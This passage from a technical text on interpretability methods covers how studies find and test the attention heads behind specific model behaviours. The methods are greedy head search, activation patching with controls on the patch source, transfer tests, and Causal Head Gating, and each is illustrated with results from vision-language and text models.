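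The search begins with the 192 heads whose outputs contribute most directly to this response. Single-head tests reduce these to 48. The search then repeatedly adds whichever head most improves the score of the whole set, up to 12 heads. The score averages two measures, how much ablating the set reduces the response and how closely patching the set reproduces it. Using both measures helps the search find heads in AND and OR arrangements.

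The table compares the selected sets with random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. Its recovery values are for patches from the prompts with more Bs.

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Removed by ablation | Recovered by patching | Random: removed / recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 99.8% | 2.0% / 4.8% |
| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 76.5% | 4.3% / 7.5% |
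| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 93.7% | 6.1% / 5.1% |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6% | 81.3% | 6.9% / 6.1% |

The response is concentrated in far fewer heads for some orders than for others. One head is nearly enough to remove the response when the Bs come first, but 12 heads still leave a third of it intact when the Cs come first.

The study also ranked heads by their individual recoveries and compared sets from that ranking with sets of the same size from the joint search. Each set's score was the sum of removal and recovery, with a maximum of 2. With one head, the joint search scored 1.88 and the ranking 1.87. With larger sets, the joint search led by 0.13 to 0.17. Some of this lead may arise because the joint search optimised this score, whereas the ranking used only recovery in one direction.

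The researchers used separate batches for selection and evaluation, but in three of the four orders, the counts determine the entire prompt, so both batches repeat the same inputs. Only the random order provides new prompts, so the results for the other three are not held-out in the usual sense. In a better test, the researchers kept the heads fixed and changed the counts, for example to 175 Bs against 25. Averaged over three new pairs of counts, removal and recovery were 1 to 10 percentage points lower than on the original counts, so the heads respond to more than the one contrast used to find them.

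### Controls on the source of the patch

Patching random heads tests whether the choice of heads matters. Patching the selected heads with activations from a different source tests what information they carry.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* includes this control in every pair. The source and target runs have different images and questions, and neither is a corrupted version of the other. In the invented pair below, the source question asks about the star and the target question asks about the heart.

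| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | star, A | plus, B | circle, C | heart, D |
| Target image | circle, E | heart, F | star, G | plus, H |

Without a patch, the target run outputs F. If the patch carries the source's answer, the output will be A. If it carries the location of that answer, panel 1, the output will be E. If it carries the request for a star, the output will be G, because the star is in panel 3 of the target image. If it carries the source's layout, the output will be H, because the heart is in panel 4 of the source image.

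Patching the binding heads' outputs gave the equivalent of E in 85.9% of cases, so these heads carry a location. From layer 30 on, patching the whole residual stream at the last token gave the equivalent of A in at least 95% of cases, so the answer itself is available by then. Measuring only whether the target's answer changed would not have distinguished the two patches.

This design also showed that patching the eight heads whose queries carry the request moved a location instead in 8.1% of held-out cases. The researchers then ranked the heads by how much their queries moved the request minus how much they moved the location. With this ranking, it took 128 heads to pass the 80% rule, but the patch then moved the request in 94.5% of cases and never moved the location. The number of heads that carry the request is therefore 8 or 128, depending on whether the patch may sometimes move the location.

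*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tests whether a model can complete a new three-token pattern by following an abstract rule shown in earlier examples. Under the ABA rule the third token repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. With no examples in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time and the ABB rule 8% of the time. Patching 16 of its 208 heads with activations from ten-example prompts raised accuracy to 56% on ABA and 73% on ABB, on 200 prompts per rule. Seven of these heads compute the pattern in abstract form, and nine retrieve the token that completes it. Patching random heads from outside the circuit left ABA accuracy below 1%.

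The two figures add up to 129%, so the patch carried information about the rule. Without that information, a patch could raise both figures by making the model more likely to repeat one of the two tokens in the prompt, but their sum could not exceed 100%. The information could still have taken the form of a specific answer, because the source prompts ended with the same two tokens as the target prompts.

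The control for this patches only the heads that work out the pattern, using a source with the same rule but entirely different tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, with one example in the target prompt, ABA accuracy was 83% whether the source's tokens matched or differed, and ABB accuracy was 83% with matching tokens and 81% with different ones. In this model, the heads seem to carry the rule in a form that barely depends on the tokens. On ABA, the source with different tokens had about 69% of the matching source's effect in Gemma 2-2B and about 52% in Qwen3-4B. The rest of the effect probably comes from information about specific tokens.

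### Does the patch carry a computation?

The heads in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* passed several weaker tests before failing this one. The study selected heads by ablation, keeping those whose removal hurt performance on one type of problem more than on the others. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching off five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on problems about clock times, and by at most 0.486 on other types of problem. For the leading head, restoring its normal activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Across the three models in the study, simple classifiers could also identify the type of problem from the selected heads. These results alone would suggest that the leading head determines which operation the model performs.

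The transfer test patches a selected head from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. Suppose the correct answer is 10:10 for the target (20 minutes before 10:30) and 10:50 for the source (20 minutes after 10:30). If the patch makes 10:50 more likely, the head may carry either the operation "add" or the answer "10:50". A same-answer control distinguishes the two by using a source that reaches 10:50 by subtraction, such as 20 minutes before 11:10. If this source raises the probability of 10:50 by as much, the patch carries the answer. A same-computation control uses a differently worded source that requires the same operation as the target, so any effect it has does not come from changing the operation.

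For the clock-time head, the patch from addition raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209, but the same-computation control raised it by 1.338. The patch therefore moved general information about the prompt, and the effect is not evidence of a specific instruction to add. The study ran the full set of controls on about 8 of its 15 combinations of model and problem type and found no clean transfer of a computation in any of them.

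This is a strong reason to be careful about naming heads after the tasks they affect, but it doesn't prove that no head holds an operation. The computation could be spread over several heads, or the target prompt's wording could override the patch. In checks with known reusable states, the transfer method worked when the target prompt didn't specify an operation. When it did, the method worked in only one of three small models trained for the purpose.

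The difference between open and specified prompts may also explain why the two studies reached such different results. The symbolic patterns had either no examples or one example of the same rule, so the patched rule never had to override another. Patching from an ABA source into a prompt with ABB examples would match the clock-time test more closely.

### Causal Head Gating

Ranking, joint patching and greedy search all build a set from tests of particular heads. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a gate for every head at once. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output before the output matrix W_O. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to maximize the probability of the correct text, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

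If a head harms the task, its gate falls. But a gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may help or may simply make no difference. To separate these cases, the researchers start from the fitted gates and fit them twice more, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. The quantity they minimise is

−Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ_h σ⁻¹(g_h)

where x is a prompt, y is the correct continuation, G is the full set of gates and g_h is the gate of head h. The function σ⁻¹ (a clipped inverse sigmoid) rises with the gate, so a positive λ pushes gates up and a negative λ pushes them down.

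| Gate when pushed up | Gate when pushed down | Role of the head |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Facilitating |
| Low | Low | Interfering |
| High | Low | Irrelevant |

The method's main advantage is that each gate reflects what its head does in combination with the others. If two heads form an AND arrangement, where the effect requires both, single-head denoising misses them, but both gates stay high even when pushed down. The method also needs only prompts with correct continuations, not matched prompt pairs, and it can handle answers that take several steps of reasoning. Because there is only one parameter per head, fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

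An OR arrangement causes more trouble. Pushing the gates down can drive one of the two to 0 while the other head still performs the task. The method then labels one head facilitating and the other irrelevant, although they are interchangeable and which head gets which label may be due to chance.

The results vary with the random seed. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates with ten seeds for each of three tasks, in four Llama 3 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. On syntax problems, 68% to 73% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 for some seed, but at most 1.5% did so for every seed. Results were more consistent on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads reached that score for every seed. They infer that a model contains several small groups of heads that can each do the task, with little overlap. This is plausible, although an imperfect fit would also produce different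 gates from different seeds. Either way, a single fit is not a reliable way to identify important heads.

Like zero ablation, the method also assumes that scaling a head's output towards zero is a fair test of its contribution. Its objective covers everything that makes the correct text likely, so a head that helps with grammar or answer format can count as facilitating. A matched prompt pair would cancel much of the effect of such general skills. A gate only turns a head up or down, so it does not show what information the head carries. To check the labels, the researchers switched off heads in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, removing interfering heads made it more likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

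### Other templates and other routes

The held-out pairs in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* had the same generator, question and kind of image as the discovery pairs. Success on them rules out heads that fit 200 pairs by luck, but not heads that work only for this template. The researchers therefore tested the same heads on other tasks, with no new search. When the question named a colour instead of a shape, patching the binding heads moved the answer in 96.9% of cases, more than on the original task.

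Larger changes had mixed results. In the list task, the model had to name the letters inside every star in a row of six panels. In the object task, it had to name a small drawing inside a circle. The researchers also ran a new search on each task, which helps explain the low scores.

| Task and patched activations | Original heads | Heads from a new search |
|---|---|---|
| List: values read at the last token | 78.5% | 83.0% |
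| List: outputs at the shape word | 53.4% | 74.8% |
| List: image keys read at the shape word | 9.9% | 10.8% |
| Object: outputs at the last token | 9.8% | 86.1% |

The two scores near 10% have different causes. For the image keys, the new search did no better with 128 heads, so the patch itself has little effect on lists. For the objects, the new search found 32 heads that worked well, so the original gaze heads were the wrong heads for that task.

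Results in the symbol-counting experiment also depended on the form of the prompt. When eight heads were selected for one order and patched on another, the recovery score ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A score below 0 means that the patch gave a worse match than no patch. However, some heads also mattered outside the symbolic task. The researchers chose eight heads using symbolic prompts with yes/no answers, then ablated them while the model judged which of two states had more support in sixteen short reports. Mean accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads. The same heads therefore contribute to both tasks, although ablation can't establish that they perform the same function in each.

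A set of heads that performs well on new templates may not be necessary. When the researchers let only the shape word and the 32 gaze heads attend to the image, the vision-language model still gave the right letter in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the gaze heads. But the model was also right in 88.2% of cases when they blocked the gaze heads from the image, because it had also read the letter at the tokens between the shape word and the end of the prompt. Blocking those tokens alone left 96.4% of answers right, and blocking both routes left 2.6%. A second search for heads that might replace the gaze heads at the last token found none, because the backup was at other positions in the prompt.

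The relay heads gave the opposite result. Blocking their attention to the text left only 7.8% of answers right in the 8-billion-parameter model, so that model depended on them. The researchers repeated the search in versions of the model with 2, 4 and 32 billion parameters. Patching the relay heads moved the answer in 84% to 96% of cases at every size. Blocking their attention left 3% of answers right in the 2-billion-parameter model, 28% in the 4-billion-parameter model, and all answers right in the 32-billion-parameter model.
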